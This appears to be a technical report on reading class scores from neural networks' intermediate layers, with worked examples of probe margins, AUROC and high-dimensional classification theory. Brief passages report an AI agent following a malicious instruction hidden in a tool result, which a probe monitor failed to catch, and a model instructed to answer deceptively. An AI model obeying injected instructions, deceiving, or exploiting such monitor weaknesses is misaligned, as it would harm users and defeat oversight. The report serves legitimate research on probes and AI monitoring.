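# Reading classification decisions from the intermediate layers of neural networks

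## From a layer's activations to a class score

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for one input is the activation at that layer, which papers also call the representation or the hidden state. The final layer converts the last activation into one score per class in an image classifier, or one score per possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model.

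The activation at an intermediate layer is a vector. If the activations for cat photographs and lorry photographs already fall in different regions of the vector space, a simple rule can tell the two classes apart before the final layer. Such a rule, called a readout, turns an activation into a class score without changing the network. Common readouts compare the activation with the average for each class, with the most similar stored examples, or with a linear boundary fitted to labelled data.

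The practice is about a decade old. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to 2015 work that trained small classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and other linguistic properties. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied it to image networks. They named the classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers, which measure temperature at many places at once without changing it.

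### Which activation to take

In an image network, the activation is usually a grid of positions with a list of numbers, called channels, at each position. One of the middle blocks of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, outputs a 14 by 14 grid with 1,024 channels, or 200,704 numbers. The early layers of another network, Inception v3, output a few million numbers, and a single probe on them would take gigabytes of storage. For ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio therefore pooled each channel over the whole grid into one number, which leaves 1,024. Pooling keeps how strongly each channel responded but discards where in the picture it responded. With enough numbers per example, a probe can fit even random labels, and its score then doesn't measure anything about the network. Pooling also guards against this problem, which is worse than the storage problem.

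A language model computes one activation per layer for every token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which a layer adds to a running vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

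The attention block (Attn) brings in information from other token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector in place. The activation $h_\ell$ is thus the token's starting vector plus everything layers 1 to $\ell$ added.

Most experiments use the activation at the last token of the prompt. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can depend on the entire prompt. Ding and Zhang (2026) point out in *Causal Tongue-Tie* that the model also computes its next token from this position. In *Geometry-Lite*, a study of harmful-prompt detection, Sim and Park (2026) put the user's message into the model's chat format, run it through the model, and keep the last token's activation from each layer before the model starts its reply.

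Using the last token's activations is a convention, and there are alternatives. One can average the activations of all tokens, which dilutes a signal present in only a few of them, or take the largest value in each coordinate, which preserves such a signal but is sensitive to outliers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which scores texts for environmental, social and governance content, reports that the last token worked best for the environmental task and the maximum for the social and governance tasks. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the last token worked better than the maximum for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models they tried. Comparing two published scores therefore requires knowing which token or tokens each came from.

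### Why read a class before the output

One reason to read a classification from an intermediate layer is that the useful information may be easier to extract there. *Perception Encoder* (2025), a paper from Meta on a family of vision models, reports that the best general-purpose image vectors came from intermediate layers rather than the final one. In language models, the final step only has to rank next tokens. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews evidence that the vector passed between layers holds much that those rankings leave out, including the sentence's syntax and the correct answers to questions the model gets wrong.

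A readout on the prompt can flag a harmful request before the model replies, with almost no extra computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Scoring every layer also shows how the classification develops through the network, which the output alone cannot show.

The input and the weights completely determine an activation, so the activation adds no new information. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) notes that an ideal classifier with access to the full input could therefore do at least as well as any readout. An intermediate layer can, however, present the same information in a form that a very simple rule can use.

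### The recipe

The procedure hardly varies from study to study. Researchers freeze the network's weights, run labelled inputs through it, and store the activations at each layer. From these they compute the reference geometry, which is what the readout will compare new activations with: the class means, the stored examples themselves, or a boundary between classes. They then run new inputs through the network and score them.

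Each layer needs its own reference geometry, because a coordinate at layer 5 has no fixed relation to the same coordinate at layer 20. The fresh inputs must also not be near-copies of the reference inputs. Some test collections contain pairs of prompts that differ by a word or two, and Sim and Park keep such variants on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a readout could score well by matching near-copies.

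### One point, four margins

A margin is a signed score for two classes, A and B. Its sign indicates the class, and its size measures how far the activation lies from the readout's boundary. In this report, a positive margin means A. This convention is arbitrary and varies between papers. Sim and Park, for example, use a positive margin to mean "safe".

In a made-up example, a layer's activations have two coordinates. Class A has its mean at $\mu_A = (2, 1)$, class B at $\mu_B = (0, 0)$, and the activation to classify is $h = (1.5, 0)$.

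The centroid readout compares the distances to the two means:

$$m^{\text{cent}} = \lVert h - \mu_B \rVert - \lVert h - \mu_A \rVert .$$

The point is 1.5 from B's mean and $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1^2} = 1.118$ from A's. The margin is 1.5 − 1.118 = +0.38, so the centroid readout assigns the point to A.

The difference-in-means readout draws a line from one class mean to the other and records how far along it the activation falls. With the zero point halfway between the means,

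$$m^{\text{dim}} = \frac{(\mu_A - \mu_B)^{\top}}{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert}\left(h - \frac{\mu_A + \mu_B}{2}\right).$$

In the example this comes to $0.5/\sqrt{5}$ = +0.22, again class A. Expanding the squares shows that $\lVert h-\mu_B\rVert^2 - \lVert h-\mu_A\rVert^2$ equals $2(\mu_A-\mu_B)^{\top}$ times the bracket above, so with this zero point the two readouts share a boundary and differ only in how the margin grows away from it. Many papers leave out the midpoint and let a later step choose the threshold. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses the name "mass-mean probe" and passes the bare product $(\mu_A-\mu_B)^{\top}h$ through a logistic function to get a probability. It also gives a version with a different boundary, which first multiplies $h$ by the inverse of the within-class covariance, the matrix that describes how activations of one class vary around their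 mean.

The nearest-neighbour readout ignores the means and looks only at stored examples close to $h$. In one form it takes a vote among the labels of the $k$ nearest. In the form that Sim and Park use, it finds the $k$ nearest examples of each class separately and compares average distances:

$$m^{\text{knn}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{b \in N_B(h)} d(h, b) \; - \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{a \in N_A(h)} d(h, a),$$

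where $N_A(h)$ and $N_B(h)$ are the two sets of neighbours. Let $k$ be 2, with A-neighbours at (1.6, 0.6) and (2, 0.9) and B-neighbours at (1.2, 0.1) and (0.8, −0.2). The average Euclidean distance is 0.52 to the B-neighbours and 0.82 to the A-neighbours. The margin is 0.52 − 0.82 = −0.30, which means B. A vote among the three nearest points also gives B, two to one. Sim and Park measure cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths; for these same neighbours it yields −0.06, a much smaller number with the same sign.

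The linear readout, or linear probe, has weights $w$ and a bias $b$ that somebody has fitted to the labelled activations, usually by logistic regression:

$$m^{\text{lin}} = w^{\top}h + b.$$

Suppose that fitting a linear classifier produces weights $w = (0.5, 4)$ and bias $b = -2.5$. For the activations $(1.5, 0)$, the margin is $0.5 \times 1.5 + 4 \times 0 - 2.5 = -1.75$, so the classifier predicts class B fairly firmly. Under logistic regression, the margin is the log-odds of class A, and −1.75 corresponds to a probability of about 15% for that class. With more than two classes, $w$ becomes a matrix with one row per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Practitioners often rescale every coordinate to a common spread before fitting.

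Two readouts put the point in A and two put it in B. They disagree because they treat the spread of each class around its mean differently, and none of them contains an arithmetic mistake. The sizes of −1.75 and +0.38 cannot be compared directly, because the first is a log-odds and the second is a difference of distances. Dividing the linear margin, −1.75, by the length of $w$ turns it into a signed distance from the boundary, −0.43.

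Raw distances are also hard to compare between networks because their activations differ in scale. Sadeghi and Becker measured the average within-class variance per coordinate in three language models and got about 0.01 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 for Gemma-3-12B. A raw distance of 1 would therefore be very large in the LLaMA model and negligible in the Gemma one.

Applying one readout at all $L$ layers gives the margin trajectory of an input,

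$$m(x) = \left(m_1(x), m_2(x), \ldots, m_L(x)\right).$$

A hypothetical trajectory of (−0.2, +0.1, +0.6, +0.9) describes an input that starts slightly on B's side, crosses to A's side at the second layer and then moves further from the boundary. Each readout produces its own trajectory for the same input, and as the example with $h$ shows, one trajectory can cross the boundary at a layer where another does not. A statement like "the network settles on the class at layer 12" is therefore always partly about the readout.

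### How to grade a readout

The plainest grade is accuracy, the share of inputs whose margin has the right sign. It depends on where zero lies, and a readout can order inputs perfectly while its zero is in the wrong place. Two other measures avoid this. For both, "positive" means an example of the class one wants to detect, and a higher score means stronger evidence for it. (If the class to detect is the one with negative margins, flip the sign.)

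AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The curve plots the share of positives above the alarm threshold against the share of negatives above it, as the threshold falls. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves that the area under this curve equals that probability. In the proof, moving along the horizontal axis amounts to going through the negatives from the highest score down, so the area is the average, over negatives, of the share of positives that score higher.

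Suppose three positive examples score 2.0, 0.6 and 0.1, and four negative examples score 0.9, −0.2, −0.5 and −1.0. The positive example scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs of one positive and one negative, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Adding 5 to every score would not change the AUROC.

A monitor in actual use, however, needs a threshold and must usually keep false alarms rare. The relevant measure is therefore the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the largest share of positives the monitor can catch while at most, say, 5% of negatives raise an alarm. In the toy data, a threshold that allows no false alarms catches one of the three positives, and one that allows a false alarm on one of the four negatives catches all three. The AUROC is 0.83 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

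A readout can have a high AUROC and still miss most or all positives at a fixed threshold. Gao tested a readout on an AI agent that had just received a tool result with a malicious instruction hidden in it. The readout had to predict whether the agent would carry out the instruction. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold chosen on separate data to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe. The test was two cases short of the 40 that Gao had set as the minimum for a firm conclusion. In two other settings, readouts that combined activations with the visible text had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 and detected 64% and 72% of positives, respectively, at the 5% setting. These detection rates are respectable but much lower than one might expect from the AUROCs.

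Choosing the threshold also takes data. Gao calculates that it takes at least 59 independent negative examples to establish with 95% confidence that a threshold's false-alarm rate is 5% or less. The rate also has to refer to the right unit. If a monitor has ten independent chances to raise an alarm during a harmless task, a 5% false-alarm rate per chance becomes about 40% per task.

### Three questions behind the same score

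A good score on any of these measures can mean different things, depending on what the labels were and what the experimenter did with the network. A readout can be used to recover the input's true label, to predict the network's output, or to find what the network uses to produce that output. People easily confuse these goals because a well-trained classifier's output usually matches the true label on ordinary inputs.

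A readout can recover the true label without predicting the model's output. Ding and Zhang gave language models yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. They fitted a linear readout on questions where the evidence in the prompt agrees with common sense, then applied it unchanged to 80 where the two conflict, such as questions about a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Across eight models, the readout recovered the answer that the evidence supports at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own answers, computed from the same token of the same prompt, were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time, so the readout was close to useless for predicting them. Readout accuracy also depended on phrasing in one of the models, where readouts fitted on one phrasing of the questions and tested on another averaged only 67%.

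To predict the network's output, one can fit the readout to the network's own answers instead of the true labels, or reuse the network's final step. The "logit lens" does the latter. It takes the matrix that converts the last activation into token scores and applies it to an earlier activation. Early layers may arrange their information differently from the last one, so the "tuned lens" first applies a correction, learned separately for each layer, that brings the result as close as possible to the final output. Barez and colleagues warn that this training can hide intermediate steps of the computation, since it pulls every layer's result towards the final output. In Ding and Zhang's experiment, the logit lens recovered the right answer from the intermediate layers with 50% to 58% accuracy, barely better than chance, while the fitted readout was almost always correct.

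What the network uses is a causal matter, and no score settles it. Belinkov puts the difficulty down to the two-step procedure: training produces the network first and the readout afterwards, and nothing ties the one to the other. The readout may rely on a trace that later layers ignore. To find out, one has to change the activation and watch the output. A simple way is to remove the component of $h$ along the readout's weights,

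$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

and let the network carry on from $\tilde h$. In the two-dimensional example (1.5, 0) becomes about (1.48, −0.18), and the linear margin of any activation whatever becomes −2.5, the bare bias. The readout is now blind. If the network's answers change as well, that is evidence that it was using something along that direction. If they stay the same the result is less clear, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

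Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a finer version of this test on Gemma-2-9B, a language model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split its activations into thousands of component features and ranked them twice, once by how closely they align with a truth readout's weights and once by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that were high in both rankings flipped the model's answer in 13% to 27% of cases, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that were high only in the readout's ranking flipped the answer in 6% of cases, compared with 1% for random features, even though it disturbed the readout's score more than removing features high in both rankings did.

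Sadeghi and Becker reached a compatible result by adding directions to activations instead of deleting parts of them. They compared a range of directions, from the difference in means to one that corrects fully for within-class covariance, to find which best detects a concept and which best shifts the model's behaviour when added. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for shifting behaviour was at least as close to the difference in means as the best detector was. A readout tuned to detect a class as well as possible may therefore be a poor guide to which direction changes the network's behaviour.

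## Two overlapping classes with a known answer

Two of the four readouts put the point (1.5, 0) in class A, and two put it in B. Which are right depends on how the classes are distributed. Suppose both classes are Gaussian and equally common, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The means are still (2, 1) for A and (0, 0) for B, so the gap between them is $\Delta = \mu_A - \mu_B = (2, 1)$. Within each class, the first coordinate has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated, so $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(4, 0.25)$.

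The log-density of a Gaussian at $h$ is a constant minus half of $(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$, which is the squared distance from the mean in units of the class's own spread. Subtracting B's log-density from A's gives the log-odds of A. The classes share $\Sigma$, so the terms quadratic in $h$ cancel and a linear rule remains:

$$\log\frac{p_A(h)}{p_B(h)} = \Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\bar\mu), \qquad \bar\mu = \frac{\mu_A+\mu_B}{2}.$$

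Here $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ is (0.5, 4) and the bias is −2.5, the same weights and bias as the linear readout in the earlier example. That readout's margin of −1.75 is therefore the true log-odds, and the readouts based on class means predict the less likely class. The point's second coordinate equals B's mean and is two standard deviations from A's. Its first coordinate is slightly nearer to A's mean, but that coordinate varies so much within each class that this is only weak evidence for A.

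### What comparing distances assumes

The centroid readout also has a linear boundary, since the difference of squared distances to the two means is $2\Delta^{\top}(h-\bar\mu)$. Apart from the factor of 2, this is the optimal rule without $\Sigma^{-1}$. Comparing distances to class means is therefore optimal if each class spreads equally in all directions. It is also optimal if $\Delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, since multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ then only changes the length of the weights.

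The margin defined earlier used plain distances. A difference of squares equals the difference times the sum, so

$$m^{\text{cent}} = \frac{2\Delta^{\top}(h-\bar\mu)}{\lVert h-\mu_B\rVert + \lVert h-\mu_A\rVert}.$$

For (1.5, 0) this is 1/2.618, the +0.38 found before. Moving the point parallel to the boundary, to (6.5, −10), keeps the numerator at 1 but reduces the margin to 0.04, because both means are now far away. The squared and unsquared margins always have the same sign, so they give the same accuracy. They can rank inputs differently, though, so their AUROCs can differ.

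To calculate how often a linear rule errs, take an activation from class A. Its score, $w^{\top}(h-\bar\mu)$, is itself Gaussian, with mean $w^{\top}\Delta/2$ and variance $w^{\top}\Sigma w$. The rule errs when the score falls below zero, which happens with probability

$$\text{error}(w) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{w^{\top}\Delta}{2\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard Gaussian below $x$. Class B gives the same result by symmetry. The fraction compares the gap between the classes along $w$ with their spread along $w$.

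The class-means direction is $w = \Delta = (2, 1)$. Its gap term is 5 and its variance is $2^2 \times 4 + 1^2 \times 0.25 = 16.25$, so the error is $\Phi(-0.620)$, or 26.8%. The optimal direction is $w = (0.5, 4)$. Its gap term is also 5, but its variance is $0.5^2 \times 4 + 4^2 \times 0.25 = 5$, so the error is $\Phi(-1.118)$, or 13.2%. The AUROC is 0.81 for class means and 0.94 for the optimum. With a threshold that allows 5% false alarms, the class-means direction detects 34% of A and the optimal direction detects 72%.

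Rescaling the coordinates, a routine preprocessing step, would remove much of this difference. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation within the classes makes comparing distances to the class means the optimal rule, because this $\Sigma$ has no correlations. Dividing by the standard deviation over all the data, which also includes the gap between the classes, is nearly as good, with an error of 13.7%.

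Rescaling can't remove correlations between coordinates. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) compares the full optimum with a rule that rescales coordinates but ignores their correlations. In one example, the simpler rule misclassifies 30.9% of cases and the optimum 6.7%. Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, bound how much worse the simpler rule can be. If $K$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, the number inside $\Phi$ keeps at least a fraction $2\sqrt{K}/(1+K)$ of its optimal size.

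In the example, $K$ is 16 and the bound allows plain class means an error of up to 29.9%, so the error of 26.8% is close to the worst case. With $K = 10{,}000$, the bound would allow 49%, which guarantees almost nothing.

### When the data change

The optimal rule is optimal only for the distribution that its weights were fitted to. Suppose we fit both rules on the original data and then apply them, unchanged, to data with a different gap between the classes but the same midpoint and $\Sigma$. The last column gives the error of the best rule for the new data.

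| Gap in the new data | Class means | Fitted optimum | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), unchanged | 26.8% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| (2, 0) | 31.0% | 41.2% | 30.9% |
| (0, 1) | 45.1% | 18.6% | 15.9% |
| (2, −1) | 35.5% | 74.9% | 13.2% |
| (−2, 1) | 64.5% | 25.1% | 13.2% |

When the gap in the low-variance coordinate disappears, the class-means rule becomes more accurate than the fitted optimum, reversing their earlier order. The fitted optimum had put eight times as much weight on that coordinate as on the other, because a small gap there separated the classes better than a large gap in a noisy coordinate. Without the gap, the heavily weighted coordinate contributes only noise. The class-means rule had relied mostly on the other coordinate, so it loses just four percentage points of accuracy and its error stays close to the best possible. If the gap changes sign instead of vanishing,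 the fitted optimum does far worse than guessing.

The opposite change, which removes the gap in the high-variance coordinate, leaves class means barely better than chance, while the fitted optimum still classifies more than four in five cases correctly. So neither rule is robust to every shift. Class means are sometimes recommended as the safer choice when the data may change, and Marks and Tegmark reserve their covariance correction for new data from the same distribution. In this example, that advice is good only if the change affects the low-variance directions. Whether real shifts do so has to be tested.

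If both classes shift together, with every activation moving up by 0.5 in the second coordinate, all scores of the fitted optimum rise by 2. Its AUROC stays at 0.94, but at the old threshold the error on class B rises from 13.2% to 41.2%. A few labelled examples from the new data would be enough to reset the threshold, but not to relearn weights in thousands of dimensions.

### Many dimensions, few examples

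So far we have assumed that the means and the covariance are known. In practice we estimate them from labelled activations, often with more coordinates than examples. A linear readout can then fit even meaningless labels perfectly.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how often this happens. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions in general position, which means that no $d$ of them are linearly dependent. Of the $2^N$ ways to label them with two classes, a boundary through the origin can separate

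$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{i}.$$

Orhan (2014) derives the formula in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* by adding one point at a time. Some separable labellings of the first $N$ points allow a boundary that passes through the new point. Shifting that boundary slightly to one side or the other gives the new point either label, so each of these labellings produces two separable labellings of all $N+1$ points. Every other separable labelling produces one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point reduces the dimension by one, so $C(N,d-1)$ labellings produce two, and $C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1)$.

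If $N \le d$, the formula gives $2^N$, so every labelling is separable. At $N = 2d$, exactly half are. A bias term acts as one more dimension, so for four points in a plane with no three on a line, $C(4,3) = 14$ of the 16 labellings are separable.

The pooled ResNet-50 activations described earlier have 1,024 coordinates. A linear readout with a bias can separate any labelling of 1,025 images, and a random labelling of 2,050 images has an even chance of being separable. Perfect accuracy on the images used for fitting is therefore meaningful only if there are well over 2,050 of them.

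Cover also asked when the fitted examples determine the class of a new point. He called the new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both separate the examples can put it in different classes. With random labels and no more examples than dimensions, every new point is ambiguous. For large $d$, his formula implies that about one new point in nine is still ambiguous when there are ten times as many examples as dimensions. Cover did not account for the clustering of real classes or the tendency of fitting procedures to put the boundary in the middle of the empty region between them, both of which help in practice.

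For logistic regression, the second of these is now a theorem. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that with far more dimensions than examples, the data are separable with high probability. No finite weights then minimise the logistic loss, because scaling up any separating $w$ always lowers it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved what happens to the direction of $w$ when plain gradient descent minimises this loss without a penalty on the size of the weights. After $t$ steps,

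$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin solution, the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples, and $\rho(t)$ grows so slowly that it stops mattering. The reason is that each example pulls on the weights with a force that shrinks exponentially as its score grows. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary still have any pull, and they alone determine the direction.

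The direction converges very slowly. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the distance between the current direction and the final one falls only as $1/\log t$, so a readout with a tiny loss can still be well short of the maximum margin. The result also depends on the training procedure. A fixed penalty on the weights generally leads to a different boundary, and the Adam optimiser can too. If one handles the bias by adding an extra coordinate that always equals 1, the limit is a maximum-margin boundary in the enlarged space, which differs slightly from the usual one.

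None of these boundaries has to resemble the optimal $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$. A maximum-margin boundary depends on a few extreme examples, whereas a class mean depends equally on every example in the class.

Fisher's linear discriminant instead estimates $\Sigma$ and plugs the estimate into the optimal formula. Bickel and Levina show that its worst-case error tends to 50% when the number of coordinates grows faster than the number of examples. The estimated covariance then has no inverse, and the usual substitute for the inverse keeps only the directions that the examples span. If the true variance is the same in all directions, the fraction of the squared gap that lies in those directions is only about the number of examples divided by the number of coordinates.

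Their alternative estimates the variance of each coordinate and sets all correlations to zero. Its worst-case error stays below 50% provided the eigenvalue ratio of the correlation matrix is bounded. On a set of leukaemia gene measurements where they estimated the ratio at roughly 30, it did much better than Fisher's rule. But if every coordinate correlates equally with every other, the ratio grows with the number of coordinates and the guarantee no longer holds. The alternative, which has 13.2% error in the two-dimensional example, still divides by the variances, so the result does not justify using raw class means.

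Fan and Fan (2007) replied that even this rule can sometimes do no better than guessing. Each coordinate of an estimated class mean has a small error, and over thousands of coordinates these errors can outweigh the difference between the class means. The two results are compatible because Bickel and Levina assume that the class means lie in a restricted set, where one can estimate them accurately even with many coordinates.

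### What the neighbours know

Nearest-neighbour readouts assume nothing about the shape of the classes, only that nearby points tend to share a label. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, worked out how well copying the label of the single nearest example can do. With unlimited examples, the nearest one is practically at $h$ itself. If a point at this location belongs to A with probability $\eta$, then $h$ and its neighbour have different labels with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$. Averaged over all locations, this gives

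$$R^* \le R_{\text{NN}} \le 2R^*(1-R^*),$$

where $R^*$ is the lowest error that any rule can achieve. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, described the result as meaning that the nearest neighbour contains half the classification information in an infinite sample. In the Gaussian example $R^*$ is 13.2%, so the bound is 22.9%. Calculating the average directly gives 18.9%, better than the class means' 26.8% without any knowledge of $\Sigma$.

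This assumes unlimited examples. The number of examples within a radius $r$ of $h$ is roughly proportional to $n r^{d}$, where $n$ is the number of stored examples and $d$ is now the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data really vary nearby. The distance to the nearest examples therefore shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$. In ten dimensions, halving this distance takes 1,024 times as many examples.

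The same scaling biases readouts that compare average distances to separate pools of A and B examples. Suppose the two classes have identical distributions, so that the correct margin is zero everywhere, but the A pool is ten times larger. In ten intrinsic dimensions, distances to A neighbours are $10^{-1/10} \approx 0.79$ times as long as those to B neighbours, so the readout is biased towards A for every input. In two dimensions the factor is about 0.32. A vote among the nearest examples is also biased towards A, because about ten of every eleven neighbours come from A.

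This difficulty was already known in 1972, when Wilson credited Patrick and Fischer with extending nearest-neighbour rules to training samples whose class proportions differ from the true ones. One can cut the larger pool to the size of the smaller, or choose $k$ for each class in proportion to the size of its pool. A constant correction to the threshold only partly works, because the bias is proportional to the distance and so is larger for inputs far from the stored examples.

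High dimension also causes a problem called hubness. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, studied how often each point appears among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the others. This count always averages $k$, but in high dimensions a few points, the hubs, have very large counts. A rough calculation shows why. The expected squared distance from a random activation to a stored example $a$ is the total variance plus $\lVert a-\mu\rVert^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the data. As the dimension grows, distances bunch around their expected values, so examples slightly closer to the mean become slightly closer to nearly everything. A nearest-neighbour readout with thousands of stored examples may therefore rely on relatively few of them, and a wrong label on a hub can cause many misclassifications.

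The choice of distance also matters. For vectors of length 1, squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both pick the same neighbours. Otherwise, cosine distance discards length, which helps if length reflects something irrelevant to the class. Cosine distance also depends on where the origin is. In the Gaussian example, B's mean is the origin, which has no direction, so the cosine between it and an activation is undefined.

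For the four neighbours used earlier, the Euclidean margin was −0.30 and the cosine margin was −0.06. Adding 10 to every coordinate leaves the Euclidean margin unchanged but shrinks the cosine margin to about −0.00008, because all the vectors now point almost the same way. Subtracting the overall mean from the activations before computing cosines removes this effect but also changes which examples count as neighbours.

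### Class means from a handful of examples

With very few examples per class, a covariance can't be estimated reliably and the nearest neighbours are far away, so class means should have an advantage. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, tested this on ResNet-50 with 1,000 kinds of object that the network had never seen in training. For every pair of classes, they assigned new images to the class with the nearer mean. Average accuracy was 92.0% with one example per class and 98.6% with five. On an untrained copy of the network it was 56%.

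They also derived a formula that predicts the error for each pair. With $n$ examples per class, the error on class A is $\Phi(-\mathrm{SNR}_A)$, where SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio and its main terms are

$$\mathrm{SNR}_A \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{S + (R_B^2/R_A^2 - 1)/n}{\sqrt{1/(nD_A) + V_B/n + V_A}}.$$

$R_A^2$ is the total variance of class A over all directions, and the signal $S$ is the squared gap between the true means, $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, divided by $R_A^2$. The average squared distance from a new A activation to the estimated mean of A is $R_A^2 + R_A^2/n$, where the second term is the average squared error of the estimate. The average squared distance to the estimated mean of B is $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 + R_A^2 + R_B^2/n$. Subtracting the first distance from the second and dividing by $R_A^2$ gives the numerator.

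If A is the more variable class, the correction is negative and members of A tend to be classified as B. This can make errors much more common in one class than in the other. In a test with two flowers, accuracy from one example was 87% on images of prairie gentian and 44% on images of plumbago.

The $D_A$ in the denominator counts the directions in which class A varies appreciably. If $\lambda_i$ are the variances along its principal axes, $D_A = (\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, which is 1 when all the variation lies along one axis and $d$ when it spreads evenly over $d$ axes. A large $D_A$ helps because deviations from the mean are then nearly at right angles to each other, so a new activation rarely resembles a stored example by chance. This is compatible with Fan and Fan's finding that extra dimensions do harm, because each new coordinate in their setting adds its own noise, whereas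 Sorscher and colleagues hold the total variance fixed and spread it over more directions.

$V_A$ and $V_B$ measure how much each class varies along the line between the means. For class A, $V_A = \Delta^{\top}\Sigma_A\Delta/R_A^4$ is the only noise term that more examples don't reduce. As $n$ grows, the ratio tends to $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/(2\sqrt{\Delta^{\top}\Sigma_A\Delta})$, the class-means result derived above. This limit is 0.620 in the two-dimensional example, so the error would be 26.8% even with unlimited examples.

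The comparison with other readouts matched the theory's predictions. Class means and a maximum-margin boundary did equally well up to about eight examples per class. With more examples, the maximum-margin boundary did better because it can take the variation around the means into account. The single nearest neighbour was worse than either for small and moderate numbers of examples, and the number it needs to overtake class means grows exponentially with dimension. When Sorscher and colleagues kept only the $D$ main directions of variation, the nearest neighbour overtook class means at about $e^{D/10}$ examples per class, or 55 for $D = 40$.

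High dimension helps specifically with learning new classes from few examples. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, point out that a layer can separate more classes at once if each class occupies few dimensions. Different terms of the formula also matter in different systems. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, found that differences in few-example accuracy between most network layers follow dimension, while differences between regions of the human visual cortex follow the distance between class means.

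Variation along the directions of the means is a serious source of error in current models too. In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) scored activations of DINOv3 7B, a large vision model, by their dot product with the normalised mean of each of 1,000 image classes. Accuracy averaged 85.5%. They then rotated each class's cloud of activations at random around its own mean, which kept the size of every cloud and the distances between the means but stopped the variation from lining up with the directions of the means. Accuracy rose to 100%. The rotation requires the true labels, so it isn't a usable classifier, but it shows that the errors came from the direction of the variation, since the same amount of variation in random directions caused none.

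### Same mean, different spread

All the linear rules above need a gap between the class means. Suppose instead that both classes are centred on the origin of a plane, A with variance 1 in every direction and B with variance 9. The centroid readout cannot separate them because their means coincide. A fitted linear readout has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 whatever its weights, because the scores of both classes are symmetric around the same value. Distance from the centre does separate them well, with an AUROC of 0.9. A nearest-neighbour readout can also detect the difference, given enough examples, since A's examples are denser near the centre and B's are denser further out.

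Trained networks can store features this way. In a small text classifier built as an interpretability exercise, linear readouts recovered seven of eight features almost perfectly but were at chance, with an AUROC of 0.49, on whether a text mentions a country. Choosing the nearer class mean was right 49.5% of the time. The network encoded this feature on the same axis as whether the text mentions food. The sign of the projection onto that axis indicated food, and a projection close to zero indicated a country. Squaring the projection gave an AUROC of 0.98 for countries. This one deliberately constructed network doesn't show how common such codes are, but it does show that information can be present even when a linear readout is at chance.

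A logistic regression can find a feature like this if its inputs include the squares and pairwise products of the coordinates, because a curved boundary in the original space becomes flat in the enlarged one. Cover's count still applies, with the number of coefficients in place of the dimension. The readout from the text classifier's eight main directions of variation had 45 coefficients and reached an AUROC of 0.97. A readout from ResNet-50's 1,024 pooled coordinates would have 525,825, enough to fit any labelling of half a million images.

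## Linear classifiers fitted at every layer

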